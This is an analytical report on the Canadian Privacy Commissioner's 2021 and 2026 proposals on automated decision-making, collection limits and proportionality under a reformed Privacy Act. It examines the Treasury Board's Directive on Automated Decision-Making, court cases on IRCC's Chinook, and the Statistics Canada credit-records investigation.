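# The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's proposals on automated decision-making in a reformed Privacy Act, 2020–2026

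## The Privacy Act and the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Privacy Act governs how more than 250 Canadian federal institutions collect, use and disclose personal information. It came into force in 1983 and has changed little since. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC), an agent of Parliament independent of the government, oversees compliance. In March 2021 the OPC, then led by Daniel Therrien, responded to a Department of Justice consultation by asking for statutory rights over automated decisions, a proportionality test for collecting personal information, and fuller notice to individuals. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) reopened the reform in 2026, and the OPC, now led by Philippe Dufresne, responded on August 5.

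The Act contains no provision on automated decisions. The federal government's rules on them are in an internal policy, the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ("the Directive"), in effect since April 2019. The OPC wants Parliament to put similar duties into law.

### What the Privacy Act requires

The Act defines personal information as recorded information about an identifiable individual. Section 4 lets an institution collect it only if it relates "directly to an operating program or activity of the institution". In 2019 the Federal Court of Appeal, ruling on credit checks for correctional officers, declined to read a necessity test into the section. An institution can therefore lawfully collect information that relates directly to a programme without showing that the information is necessary. For this reason, both rounds of reform have produced proposals to replace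 the section.

Once an institution holds the information, other sections govern its use and disclosure. The Act also requires the institution to take reasonable steps to keep information accurate, up to date and complete when using it in a decision that directly affects the person. This duty applies to all such decisions, whether or not they are automated.

Individuals have two main rights: to request the personal information an institution holds about them, and to request a correction. If the institution refuses the correction, they can have it attach a note of the request to the record. An applicant could use the right of access to obtain a risk score that a system had placed on their file, but the Act would not oblige the department to explain how the system arrived at the score.

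A person who thinks an institution has broken the Act can complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can also investigate without a complaint. The Commissioner can summon witnesses and compel documents, but after investigating can only report findings and make recommendations, which the institution may decline. If the dispute is about refused access, the complainant can then go to the Federal Court, as can the Commissioner with the complainant's consent. The Act does not provide this option for improper collection, use or disclosure, so a complainant in those cases must rely on ordinary judicial review.

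The OPC does not control the text of the Act or the policies under it. The Department of Justice is responsible for the Act as legislation and ran the consultation that the OPC answered in 2021. TBS maintains the Directive and writes the administrative policies on how departments should apply the Act.

### From questionnaire to impact level

The Directive concerns administrative decisions, meaning government decisions that affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of the person making such a decision. Before a department uses one, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme must complete and publish a scored questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment.

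According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page of May 2026, the current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Most of these points are for the data a system uses (55) and its impact on people (52). The rest are for the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15) and the type of decision (8). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, including consultations, data quality, audit trails, recourse and privacy safeguards. The department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, places the system in one of four levels.

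The level determines the duties. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied from April 2023 to June 2025 scaled them as follows.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same, plus published documentation on the system | As Level III |
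| Explanation | General explanation, published | Individual explanation with any denial or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | One outside expert or a journal publication | As Level II | Two outside experts or a journal publication |
| Human intervention | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
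| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

Other duties applied at every level. The department had to set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias before launch and to monitor outcomes afterwards. It had to keep the data traceable, consult its lawyers from the concept stage, and publish information on how well the system worked. It also had to tell clients about any recourse "available to them". This duty covered whatever appeal the programme already had and did not create a new one.

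Suppose a system that ranks benefit applications for officers scores 90 of 169 on risk and 62 of 77 on mitigation. The mitigation score is 80.5% of the maximum, so the department deducts 15% from the risk score, leaving 76.5, or 45% of 169. This puts the system in Level II. The department must post a notice, have one expert review the system, and explain each denial to the applicant, but it may let the system decide without a human.

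With one fewer mitigation point, the department would have 61 of 77, just short of 80%, and would lose the deduction. Its score would go back to 90, or 53%, which is Level III, even though the system's effect on applicants had not changed. At Level III, a human must make the final decision, the deputy head must approve the system, staff must take courses, and the department must publish documentation about how the system works.

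The same step applies higher up the scale. A system with 88% of the maximum risk points belongs in Level IV, but full mitigation credit lowers its score to just under 75%, so the department's own deputy head approves it instead of the Treasury Board. Under the instructions, officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. This rule is cautious for the mitigation questions, but for the risk questions it means that officials' lack of knowledge lowers the score.

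Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, assessed its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool. The tool looks for risk patterns in past cases and flags new temporary residence applications that match them, so that officers can verify documents. According to a copy of the assessment on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, IRCC scored the tool at 34 for risk and 34 for mitigation on an earlier version of the questionnaire, which made it Level II. IRCC answered that the algorithm would be a trade secret, which added three points. It also stated that applicants learn the results of a verification but not whether one of the tool's risk patterns prompted it.

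### Scope and exclusions

The Directive covers partial as well as full automation. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dated June 2025, a system is in scope if it contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that only produce a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file, and software that filters résumés before interviews. Hand-written rules can qualify as readily as machine learning if they take the place of judgment. The Directive does not cover systems that only apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, nor does it cover spam filters or chatbots that direct people to government websites.

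The Directive binds only about 97 departments, while the Privacy Act covers more than 250 institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency, which handles tax information on nearly every adult in the country, is excluded because of its founding statute. The Invest in Canada Hub is also excluded. The Department of National Defence counts as a department under the Directive, but the Canadian Armed Forces do not.

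The Directive also excludes national security systems. TBS encourages departments that use them for administrative decisions to follow as many of the requirements as they can without harming security, and suggests that some could still publish an impact assessment. The 2023 text also excluded agents of Parliament by name, including the OPC. The OPC was therefore not subject to the policy requirements it wants written into law. This is sensible because the OPC has to stay independent of the Treasury Board, but it is awkward to explain to the public.

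The Directive applies to systems that a department developed or procured after April 1, 2020. It applies to older systems only if a department changes them significantly, for instance by extending them to a new group of clients. Routine maintenance is not a significant change, nor is retraining a model if its capabilities stay much the same. The Directive covers pilots whose outputs affect real people, but not laboratory tests. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask the Government of Canada's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, an internal committee, for an exception.

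### Who can enforce it

Enforcement stays inside the government, where the Office of the Chief Information Officer at TBS oversees compliance. The 2023 text allowed the Treasury Board to respond to a breach with any measure the Financial Administration Act permits, and referred to a general framework of consequences for institutions and individual officials. The text set no fine and gave no outside body the power to investigate.

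The OPC has no mandate to enforce the Directive. Government policy requires departments to notify the OPC of planned systems that could affect privacy, and the OPC can investigate a system that may breach the Privacy Act. But a department could skip the peer review or fail to publish an impact assessment without breaching that Act.

The person affected has the same options as before the Directive. They can use the programme's own appeal, complain to the OPC about the handling of their information, or ask the Federal Court for judicial review. Mabkhout argues in the law journal *Lex Electronica* that directives of this kind lack true binding legal status, and uses this Directive as the Canadian example. A lawyer can try to use a breach of the Directive as evidence of an unfair process, but the breach does not by itself give the client a remedy.

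Courts have heard cases about Chinook, software that IRCC officers use to process temporary residence applications. In *Haghshenas v. Canada*, an applicant argued that a visa officer had used artificial intelligence in refusing a work permit. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Justice Brown found that the officer had made the decision, and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether AI had contributed to it.

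In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a 2024 case, the applicants wanted the court record to include the working notes generated by the Chinook software, its risk indicators and the underlying spreadsheet. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Justice Battista refused essentially because their challenge was about a mismatch between the evidence and the officer's reasons, which the court could decide without the extra material. The ruling leaves room for a more specific request, but an applicant would have to plead a particular complaint about the software, which is hard to do without knowing that a risk indicator was applied to their file.

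### Amendments, 2023 to 2025

TBS has revised the Directive more often than Parliament has revised the Privacy Act. Seven amendments from the third review took effect on April 25, 2023. According to the Government of Canada's notice *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, they extended the Directive to internal services such as hiring and the security screening of employees, and required departments to publish the impact assessment and the peer review findings before launch. They strengthened the rules on bias testing, data governance and explanation, introduced measures on inclusion, and added questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities. They also required a review every two years. New systems had until October 25, 2023 to comply, and existing ones until April 25, 2024.

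For the fourth review, TBS consulted until January 8, 2025 and planned to publish in late spring, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* page. Its draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), went further than the 2023 round in several places. Departments would test systems for accuracy and human rights infringements as well as bias. They would record complaints, unexpected effects and every time an officer overrode the system, and act on what they found. Recourse would have to be "timely, effective, and easy to access". Notice would extend to Level I, and every system would need a senior official's approval.

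But the TBS draft also proposed deleting the section on consequences for non-compliance, the duty to release government-owned source code, and the list naming the OPC and other agents of Parliament as excluded. In exchange, TBS proposed more central supervision. Before launching a system, departments would send TBS a summary of how it met the requirements, and TBS would monitor implementation and publish an annual overview.

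The new version of the directive replaced the 2023 text on June 24, 2025. Systems that departments had developed or procured before that date had until June 24, 2026 to comply. The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector* and *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada, both report this deadline.

The Government of Canada's current tool page shows that part of the draft survived. It cites subsection 6.1.1 of the Directive for publication on the Open Government Portal and 6.1.3 for the duty to review, approve and update assessments, as the draft did. It also cites a reporting requirement at 6.5.2, the number the draft gave to the summary for TBS. The 2023 text had no subsection 6.5.2.

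The current Directive does not fully match the draft. The duty to consult lawyers is now at 6.3.12 instead of 6.3.10, so TBS either added provisions on quality assurance or split existing ones. These references do not show whether TBS adopted the more contentious proposals, above all the deletion of the consequences section, which was the only passage that set out the possible consequences of a breach.

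### The Directive in practice

In November 2025, the government released its first register of AI systems, with entries from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), Das, Tessono and colleagues analysed all 409 entries. They counted the structured fields, such as users, developers and status, and coded the descriptions using a framework that separates algorithmic decision-making, bureaucratic process and human discretion. They found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39% were in production. About 21% used personal information, and the entries for another 24% did not specify data practices.

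The finding most relevant to the Directive is that few entries showed a completed Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Das and colleagues read this as a sign of a gap between the formal requirement and the systems on the register. They may well be right, but the register also covers systems that play no part in administrative decisions and so need no assessment, and systems still in development may not have reached the point when publication is required. The researchers studied what departments reported and did not audit the systems.

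The 86% of systems that they count as serving government employees surely include some office tools that the Directive does not cover. But a tool that scores a traveller or summarises an applicant's file for an officer also has an employee as its user, and the Directive does cover it, so the figure does not show how much of the register is out of scope. One Canada Border Services Agency system on the register, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information. Its entry gives almost no indication of how officers review the flags.

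Das and colleagues cite a finding that only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen, had a publicly available government assessment. Joanna Redden of Western University built the underlying database from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests, as CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported, and 95% of the tools belonged to federal agencies. The 4% is not a compliance rate, because the database includes tools from other levels of government and was not limited to those the Directive covers. Even if the Directive covered only a quarter of the tools, most of those would lack a public assessment. The law professor Scassa likewise writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the open government portal, "and some are".

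Chinook, which IRCC uses in processing visas, study permits and work permits, does not appear on the register under that name. Das and colleagues could not tell whether IRCC had left it out or listed it under another description. It is also unclear whether the Directive applies to Chinook. TBS treats software that presents information from several sources to an officer as in scope, and that description fits Chinook well. But IRCC introduced Chinook in 2018, two years before the cut-off, so the Directive applies only if IRCC has modified it significantly since then. IRCC makes that judgment in the first instance.

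## The 2021 proposals on automated decisions

In November 2020 the Department of Justice opened a public consultation on modernising the Privacy Act. Its proposals covered the whole Act, and automated decisions took up one short item in a list of possible new rights. *Respect, Accountability, Adaptability*, the department's discussion paper, suggested aligning the Act with federal policy on automated systems, which in practice meant the Directive. People would know when they were dealing with such a system, what types and sources of personal information it used, and generally how it worked. The department wanted the new rules to stay flexible and technologically neutral so the government could adjust them with experience. It also raised possible exceptions for contexts such as law enforcement and national security.

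All of this is information about systems, and a department could publish it on a web page without telling a person why a system had rejected their claim. The Directive already went further, requiring departments to explain individual denials from Level II upwards. Bill C-11, the private-sector privacy bill that the government had just tabled, also went further by including a right to an explanation, as Cofone, Qarri and Wiener (2021) noted in *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*. If the proposals and the bill had both become law unchanged, privacy law would have entitled a bank customer to an explanation of an automated refusal, but not a person refused a federal benefit.

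The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) sent its response, *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, to the justice minister on March 22, 2021. The OPC asked for a statutory definition of automated decision-making, a right to a meaningful explanation, a right to human intervention, and a duty on institutions to log and trace the personal information they use in automated decisions. It also proposed a standard for explanations and a minimum level of explanation for cases where secrecy prevents a full one.

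### Origins in the PIPEDA consultation

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) had developed most of these ideas for PIPEDA, the private-sector law. In January 2020 it began a consultation on artificial intelligence that drew 86 submissions, and it commissioned a report from Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University. The OPC published its conclusions in *A Regulatory Framework for AI* (2020), in the same month as the Justice paper. They included a right to a meaningful explanation, a right to contest automated decisions, and a traceability duty to make both rights workable.

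The OPC modelled the explanation right on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, so the information is a general description of the system. Article 15 applies when the person asks, which can be after a decision. The OPC cited only Article 15 in 2020 and all three articles in 2021.

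The right to contest matters more in government than in business. In 2020 the OPC presented it as a supplement to the right to withdraw consent, for customers who objected to a decision but wanted to keep the service. Justice Canada pointed out that federal institutions mostly rely on legal authority instead of consent. A benefit claimant therefore usually has no consent to withdraw. The OPC also argued that explanation and contestation are particularly important in the public sector because government decision-makers must respect natural justice and procedural fairness.

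### Why a statute

The Directive already dealt with explanations and human involvement, so the OPC had to show why Parliament should act too. It quoted Teresa Scassa, who wrote that the duty to comply with a directive and the sanctions are both internal to government, and that "Directives do not create actionable rights for individuals". Under a statutory right, a claimant who received no explanation could complain that the department had broken the law. The remedy would depend on the Commissioner's powers and on access to the Federal Court, which the OPC addressed in separate requests.

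A statute is also harder to weaken than the Directive, parts of which TBS can delete without a vote in Parliament. But TBS can strengthen it just as quickly. To address this, the OPC proposed that the Act set rights that did not depend on any particular technology, and that guidance explain how to apply them to new systems.

The OPC did not want to copy the Directive in full. It conceded that the "specific risk-based manner" in which the Directive implements its obligations "may not be suitable in law", but gave no reason. One possible reason is that a claimant's legal rights should not depend on a score the department gives its own system. Without risk tiers, however, a department would owe the same explanation for a decision on a fishing licence as for one on a work permit.

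Cofone and colleagues took the opposite view and asked Parliament to legislate the risk-based approach. Explanations would become more detailed as the effect on the person increased, and the degree of human involvement would depend on the risk. They would also add a right to contest decisions. This combination looks stronger than the OPC's version, because individual rights help only people who know about and use them, while tiered duties bind a department before anyone complains. The approach would work only if someone other than the department could check the risk score.

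### The definition

In 2021 the OPC asked Parliament to define automated decision-making but did not suggest a wording. The wording would affect which decisions the law covered. The GDPR's right to contest covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Quebec's Bill 64, then before the provincial legislature, had a similar limit. In 2020 the OPC had argued against words like "solely" and "exclusively" because an organisation could escape its duties by adding a nominal human step.

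That argument applies especially to the federal government, where many systems advise an officer who makes the formal decision. A definition limited to full automation would exclude IRCC's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, for example. The OPC did not repeat the argument in its 2021 submission, so Justice could adopt the narrower European wording and still say that it had defined the term.

In *Policy Proposals for PIPEDA Reform to Address Artificial Intelligence Report*, which the OPC commissioned, Cofone (2020) suggested a short statutory definition of automated decision-making, with OPC guidelines to fill it out. His sample guideline covered any decision in which a machine learning algorithm suggests an outcome or narrows the options, "even with human involvement". This includes cases where an officer approves whatever the system recommends. But it omits systems built on hand-written rules,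 which the Directive includes and whose refusals of claims can be just as final.

### The explanation and its fallback

Under the OPC's proposed standard, an explanation would have to allow the person to understand two things:

1. the nature of the decision and the relevant personal information behind it; and
2. the rules that define the processing, and the decision's principal characteristics.

The wording is adapted from Cofone's report. Cofone proposed an explanation of the decision "or" of the rules, to accommodate both sides of an academic debate over whether explanations should be about the decision or the technology. The OPC changed "or" to "and", so a department would have to explain both.

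Where trade secrets or security classification prevent such an explanation, the OPC would require disclosure of at least the type of personal information collected or used, why it is relevant, and its likely impact on the individual. This was a retreat from 2020, when the OPC wrote that no one should be denied an explanation because of trade secrets, since some meaningful explanation is always possible without revealing them. The OPC may have wanted a fallback because classified information is a more common problem in government than in business, but that does not explain why the fallback extends to trade secrets.

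In an invented case, Maya Tremblay receives a federal housing benefit. A scoring system checks her claim each year and suspends payment automatically if the score reaches 70. Every claim starts at 20 points. The system adds 12 for each change of address in the past year, 18 for a bank account shared with another claimant, and 12 if reported income is below the figure in tax records. Tremblay scores 74. She has moved only once, but the department received the new address from two sources and counted it twice.

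| Invented document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Full explanation | "Our system suspended your payments because your claim scored 74 and the limit is 70. It started at 20. We added 24 for two changes of address, 18 for a bank account you share with another claimant, and 12 because your reported income was below the figure in your tax records." |
| Fallback explanation | "We used your address history, banking details and income. This information helps us find claims that may contain errors. It may affect your payments." |
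| Log entry | Change of address, March 3, source: claimant's online form. Change of address, March 5, source: tax records. Shared account, source: payment file. Reported income, source: claim form. Income for comparison, source: tax records. |

With the full explanation, Tremblay can see the mistake at once. Correcting it lowers her score by 12 points to 62, which is below the limit. Under the fallback, she gets the category "address history" but not the entries, so she does not know that the department has recorded two moves. She also does not get her score, the limit or the weight of each item. The department does not even have to tell her that a system made the decision, because the OPC included the nature of the decision in the full standard but not in the minimum.

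The other two elements add little. The department could send the same sentence on relevance to every claimant. "Likely impact" could mean either the suspension, which Tremblay already knows about, or how her address history affected the result, which would be useful to her. The OPC also did not propose a test for what counts as a trade secret or say who would check the claim. A department that treats its algorithm as a trade secret, as IRCC did with the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, could give every applicant the shorter version.

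Cofone's report contains a better test, that an explanation should be detailed enough for the person to contest the decision, and the fallback does not meet it. He also argued that trade secrets should not keep people from essential information about a decision, and distinguished explanations of a particular decision from explanations of how the model works internally. The first kind can be given without revealing the trade secret. For example, the department could tell Tremblay that her payments would have continued if she had one recorded move instead of two, while revealing almost nothing about its formula. Where even this is too sensitive, Cofone suggested protective orders or filing under seal, which courts already use for other confidential evidence.

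Tremblay's system is easy to explain because it adds up points. A machine learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that no list of points can capture. Cofone replied that some explanation is always possible, since an organisation can at least disclose the inputs, the training data and the model. That would satisfy an expert, but it would hardly meet the OPC's aim of giving the person reasons "in understandable terms". For machine learning models, the OPC's second requirement, on rules, would be much harder to meet than the first.

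### Contesting a decision

In the body of its submission, the OPC recommended a statutory right "to contest automated decisions to a person", but its closing list of recommendations refers instead to a right to "human intervention", "as currently supported by" the Directive. A right to contest applies after the decision, when the person asks someone to reconsider it, whereas human intervention can also mean that an officer approves the decision before it is issued, as the Directive requires at Levels III and IV. A government drafting from the list alone could therefore follow the recommendation without giving anyone a way to challenge a decision.

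Cofone and colleagues were clearer about the right to contest. They acknowledged that the Directive does not directly provide one, and defined it as a right to have a person review the decision for individual or systemic problems. They thought it could reduce litigation by settling disputes inside the department. In Tremblay's case, an officer who compared the two address entries could restore her payments in minutes.

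Neither submission specified whether the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision, must see the log, or must be someone other than the officer who first approved it. These details would determine whether the review was meaningful. The Cofone submission also proposed a duty to tell people when they can ask for an explanation. The OPC had recommended this duty for businesses in 2020 but did not repeat it for government. Without it, the people least familiar with the system would be the least likely to use the right to an explanation.

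OpenMedia, a Canadian digital rights group, reported in its submission that 82% of its survey respondents wanted a right to request human involvement, and 81.3% wanted a right to know when federal institutions use artificial intelligence to make decisions that affect them. People who answer a campaign group's survey probably care more about privacy than most, so the figures are weak evidence of general opinion.

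### Logs, inferences and design

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) said traceability would let a department locate the personal information a machine used to reach a decision. Without it, an official could not give Tremblay an accurate explanation or review her case properly. According to Cofone, 67% of respondents to the 2020 consultation supported traceability. He also noted that a log can fill gaps in an explanation when trade secrecy blocks other disclosures. If Tremblay could obtain her log entry, she would find the duplicate address even if she received only the fallback explanation. The OPC did not ask for individuals to receive the log, though Cofone and colleagues assumed that they could.

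The OPC's proposed logging duty covers personal information only. A log could satisfy it but omit the software version and the rules in force at the time of the decision, both of which a reviewer would need to reproduce the score. The OPC also set no retention period. Institutions must now typically keep information used in a decision for two years, but the Department of Justice proposed replacing this rule with a duty to keep information no longer than reasonably required. Unless the Act set a separate period for logs, a department could then delete a log before the person affected asked for it.

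A log of one person's data will not reveal discrimination across thousands of cases. Cofone and colleagues cited the United Kingdom, which stopped using algorithms in welfare, immigration and asylum cases in 2020 after allegations of racist patterns. They explained that a system can discriminate without using race, because a postal code may stand in for it. Austin and Slane (2021), in *Public consultation on the Privacy Act*, proposed annual reports on accuracy and bias in the government's use of artificial intelligence tools, a remedy better suited to this problem.

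The OPC also supported three of Justice's proposals that would apply before a decision. The first would clarify that an institution "collects" personal information when it infers something about a person. Creating Tremblay's score would count as a collection, so the department would have to justify it under the Act's new collection test. The OPC argued that inferences can reveal matters such as political affinity, financial class or race, often without the person's knowledge. For PIPEDA, it had instead asked for a definition of personal information that expressly includes inferences. According to Cofone, the OPC had already treated inferences as personal information in a Privacy Act complaint, so the more useful change for government was to limit when institutions may create them.

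Justice also proposed to legally require privacy impact assessments for new or substantially modified programmes that use personal information for administrative purposes. The main text of its paper would also require them for profiling that involves sensitive information, but an extra comma in an annex appears to extend this to all profiling. The OPC restated the narrower version and welcomed it. It agreed that institutions should submit their assessments to the Commissioner, but wanted discretion over which ones to answer because it expected to receive many.

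Finally, Justice proposed to widen the definition of "administrative purpose". The term currently means using personal information in a decision-making process that directly affects the person, and some of the Act's rules on notice, correction and retention are looser for other uses. The new definition would cover any practice that could directly affect the individual, whether or not it involved a decision. Justice expected this to bring the design and development of AI systems under the Act's full protections, and the OPC agreed.

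They may have been too optimistic. If the department trained its scoring system on past claimants' files, the training would affect future claimants like Tremblay, but it would not obviously "directly affect" the past claimants. Austin and Slane called direct impact a loose standard and pointed out that many effects of such systems fall on groups. They also objected that "administrative" was still undefined, which left it unclear how much police and national security work the term covered.

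### Policing and national security

Austin and Slane disagreed most strongly with Justice over the exceptions. Justice had suggested that disclosing details of automated systems in policing and national security could harm the public interest. They replied that secrecy would do more harm, because it would undermine public trust, and quoted the Supreme Court's statement in *R. v. Mentuck* that police tactics are presumptively a matter of public concern. They recommended no exceptions to the transparency and accountability requirements for automated decisions. The Directive already excludes national security systems, so an exception in the Act would leave those systems outside both sets of rules.

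The OPC did not address this exception in its section on automated decisions. Its fallback implies a middle position, since a person affected by a classified system would still receive the three minimum elements. Even these could compromise an active investigation, because a letter listing the types of information used would alert the suspect. Austin and Slane did not discuss that difficulty. But an institution that cannot notify suspects could still be held accountable in other ways. For its general transparency rules, Justice Canada had suggested that institutions unable to publish sensitive information could keep records for the Privacy Commissioner to inspect.

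## The 2021 proposals on collection, notice and enforcement

A right to an explanation applies only after an institution has collected someone's information and used it. The consultation also covered the earlier question of what the institution may collect. In place of section 4's test of a direct link to a programme, Justice Canada proposed to allow only what is "reasonably required" for the institution's functions or activities, unless another Act of Parliament expressly authorises the collection. To decide what is reasonably required, an institution would have to consider four factors:

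1. the specific purpose, particularly whether it is law enforcement or national security;
2. the means of collection;
3. whether less intrusive means would achieve the purpose at a comparable cost and with comparable public benefits; and
4. how intrusive the collection is compared with the public interests at play.

### Why "reasonably required"

The usual word in privacy law is "necessary", which appears in provincial laws and the GDPR. A separate Treasury Board policy, the Directive on Privacy Practices, already required federal institutions to collect only what is "demonstrably necessary".

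Justice worried that the courts or the Commissioner would read such a word strictly and make it harder for institutions to carry out their mandates. Its main example was big data and artificial intelligence, where a department building a fraud model may get better predictions from more data without being able to show that it needs any particular item. Police investigators often cannot know in advance which information they will need. Justice conceded that "required" carried some of the same risk, and counted on the list of factors to keep the test flexible.

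But Justice also wrote that its standard would in practice be "essentially equivalent to leading international standards", most of which require necessity. It is hard to see how both could be true. The new phrase could solve the problem only by letting institutions collect more data for AI systems than a necessity rule would, which would make it a weaker standard.

The problem may also have been smaller than Justice feared. Scassa recalls in *Safeguarding Personal Data in the Proposal for Reform of the Privacy Act* that Therrien took necessity to mean that an institution had to consider what information it required for a legitimate, specific and sufficiently important public goal, not that the information had to be absolutely necessary. A court could still have interpreted necessity more strictly.

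Federal bodies appeared comfortable with the proposed wording, according to Justice Canada's *Highlights of the online public consultation*. The Canadian Bar Association opposed it and questioned why the standard for government should differ from the necessity rule that Bill C-11 proposed for business. Many other respondents also wanted a "necessity" standard.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada called "reasonably required" workable if the aim was to make the law clearer while producing results similar to those of necessity and proportionality. It said it "remains to be seen" whether courts would interpret the two standards in the same way, and asked for changes to the factors to make that more likely.

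### The OPC's changes to the factors

Collecting information is necessary if an institution needs it for its purpose, but proportionate only if that purpose justifies the intrusion. If the government wanted to know exactly what every household spends on alcohol, for example, it might well need everyone's purchase records, but few people would think the statistic worth the loss of privacy. According to FIPA (2026), a privacy association in British Columbia, a House of Commons committee heard testimony on whether to treat proportionality separately from necessity and decided that it was vital in its own right.

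The OPC wanted institutions to identify "specific, explicit and lawful" purposes for collecting information. An institution that defines its purpose broadly can justify collecting almost anything, and the Supreme Court has warned that stating an objective too broadly exaggerates its importance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the OPC had told institutions that saying a measure "supports public health" was not enough. The OPC also wanted a clear link to legal authority, because institutions had interpreted section 4 generously. However, its redraft is partly circular, because an institution deciding what is reasonably required would consider, among other things, whether the information is limited to what is reasonably required.

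The OPC left the second factor, on the means of collection, unchanged. It objected to the words "comparable cost" in the third, which would let an institution reject a less intrusive method for being slightly more expensive. The OPC called this "plainly inappropriate". It accepted that cost was relevant, but as one consideration among many, since protecting privacy is sometimes worth paying for. Yet its recommended list keeps "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits to the public" word for word, so Justice could have adopted the list in full without fixing the problem.

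The OPC's fourth and most important change was to have the Act require that the intrusion on privacy be proportionate to the public interest. The more severe the effect on privacy, the more pressing the public goal would have to be. Justice had proposed only that institutions compare intrusiveness with the public interest, so an institution could find the intrusion excessive and collect the information anyway.

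The recommended text does not achieve this. Its test is whether the loss of privacy is "proportionate to the degree of intrusiveness of the collection", which, read literally, compares the loss of privacy with nearly the same thing. The public interest appears only at the end, in a phrase with a word missing. The OPC also put proportionality in a list of factors "to be taken into account", although elsewhere in the submission it had called for a "distinct requirement" and warned that a list without a clear threshold might not give enough guidance. A separate sentence prohibiting disproportionate collection would have been simpler.

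Finally, the OPC added "any other relevant factors in the circumstances" to make clear that the list was not exhaustive. This would let an institution consider the effect on a vulnerable group, for example, but also cite its own convenience.

The OPC wanted the same changes to a related proposal, which would let institutions use or disclose information for a new purpose when "reasonably required" in the public interest. The existing provision on public-interest disclosure requires that the public interest "clearly outweigh" the invasion of privacy or that the disclosure clearly benefit the person. Without an explicit proportionality requirement, the reform could have weakened this part of the Act.

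### Statistics Canada and the credit records

In October 2018, news reports revealed that Statistics Canada planned to collect banking data on 500,000 households without their knowledge or consent. It then emerged that the agency had already obtained credit records from TransUnion, one of the country's two main credit bureaus. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (OPC) received 103 complaints. Its investigation report, *Statistics Canada* (2019), covers both projects.

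| | Credit records | Bank transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measuring household debt | Measuring household spending |
| Scale | About 44 million records on some 24 million people | 500,000 households a year, with a new group each year |
| Contents | About 600 data elements, including social insurance numbers and mortgage balances, with history back to 2002 | Every payment, purchase and deposit, with payees and account balances |
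| Alternatives Statistics Canada considered | A survey | A larger spending survey; anonymised data from banks |
| Status | TransUnion sent records until November 2018 | Statistics Canada collected nothing |
| Finding under section 4 | Complaints not well founded | No finding, but serious concerns about legal authority |
| Necessity and proportionality | Not demonstrated | Not demonstrated |

The section 4 result depended on how the companies stored their data. The Statistics Act gives the agency access to records that an organisation "maintains". TransUnion drew the credit data from a single existing database, so the OPC found the collection lawful. The banks kept customer data in separate databases and would probably have had to compile new records, which the OPC thought the agency could not demand. A bank that kept everything in one database would have had a weaker objection, even though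 its customers would have lost just as much privacy.

The OPC then applied its own four-part test, which was not legally binding: whether a measure is necessary for a specific need, whether it is likely to be effective, whether the loss of privacy is proportional, and whether a less intrusive method exists. The OPC accepted that both projects could serve a pressing public goal. But Statistics Canada had not said how precise its statistics needed to be, so nobody could tell how much data it needed. It also had not shown that it checked whether it needed each of the 600 credit data elements.

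Statistics Canada had tested a credit survey and found that people either did not have the information or found it too burdensome to gather. It said that neither alternative to the bank data would fill its data gaps. The OPC was not persuaded and pointed to paid panels, aggregate data, and surveys with extra sampling of small groups as options. The statistical offices of the United Kingdom and New Zealand told the OPC that they received only aggregate credit and financial data from private companies.

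Statistics Canada also argued that its collections were proportional because it kept the data confidential and published only aggregates. The OPC replied that this reasoning would put no limit on what the agency could collect. It compared the line-by-line banking data to "total state surveillance" and doubted that any public objective could justify it. It also dismissed the agency's point that the sample was under 3% of households, because sampling a new group each year would eventually cover virtually everyone. At under 3% a year that would take more than 33 years, so the OPC's stronger argument was about how much the records would reveal about each household.

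Justice's four factors would have made Statistics Canada consider these issues, but might not have changed the outcome. The agency gave lower costs as one reason for using company data, so it could have rejected panels and larger surveys as too expensive. It could also have made the comparison in the fourth factor and repeated that its statistics were anonymous. The banking project would almost certainly have failed a binding proportionality requirement. The credit project might have met one with fewer people and fewer data elements, because the OPC's main objection was that the agency had not justified the amount of data.

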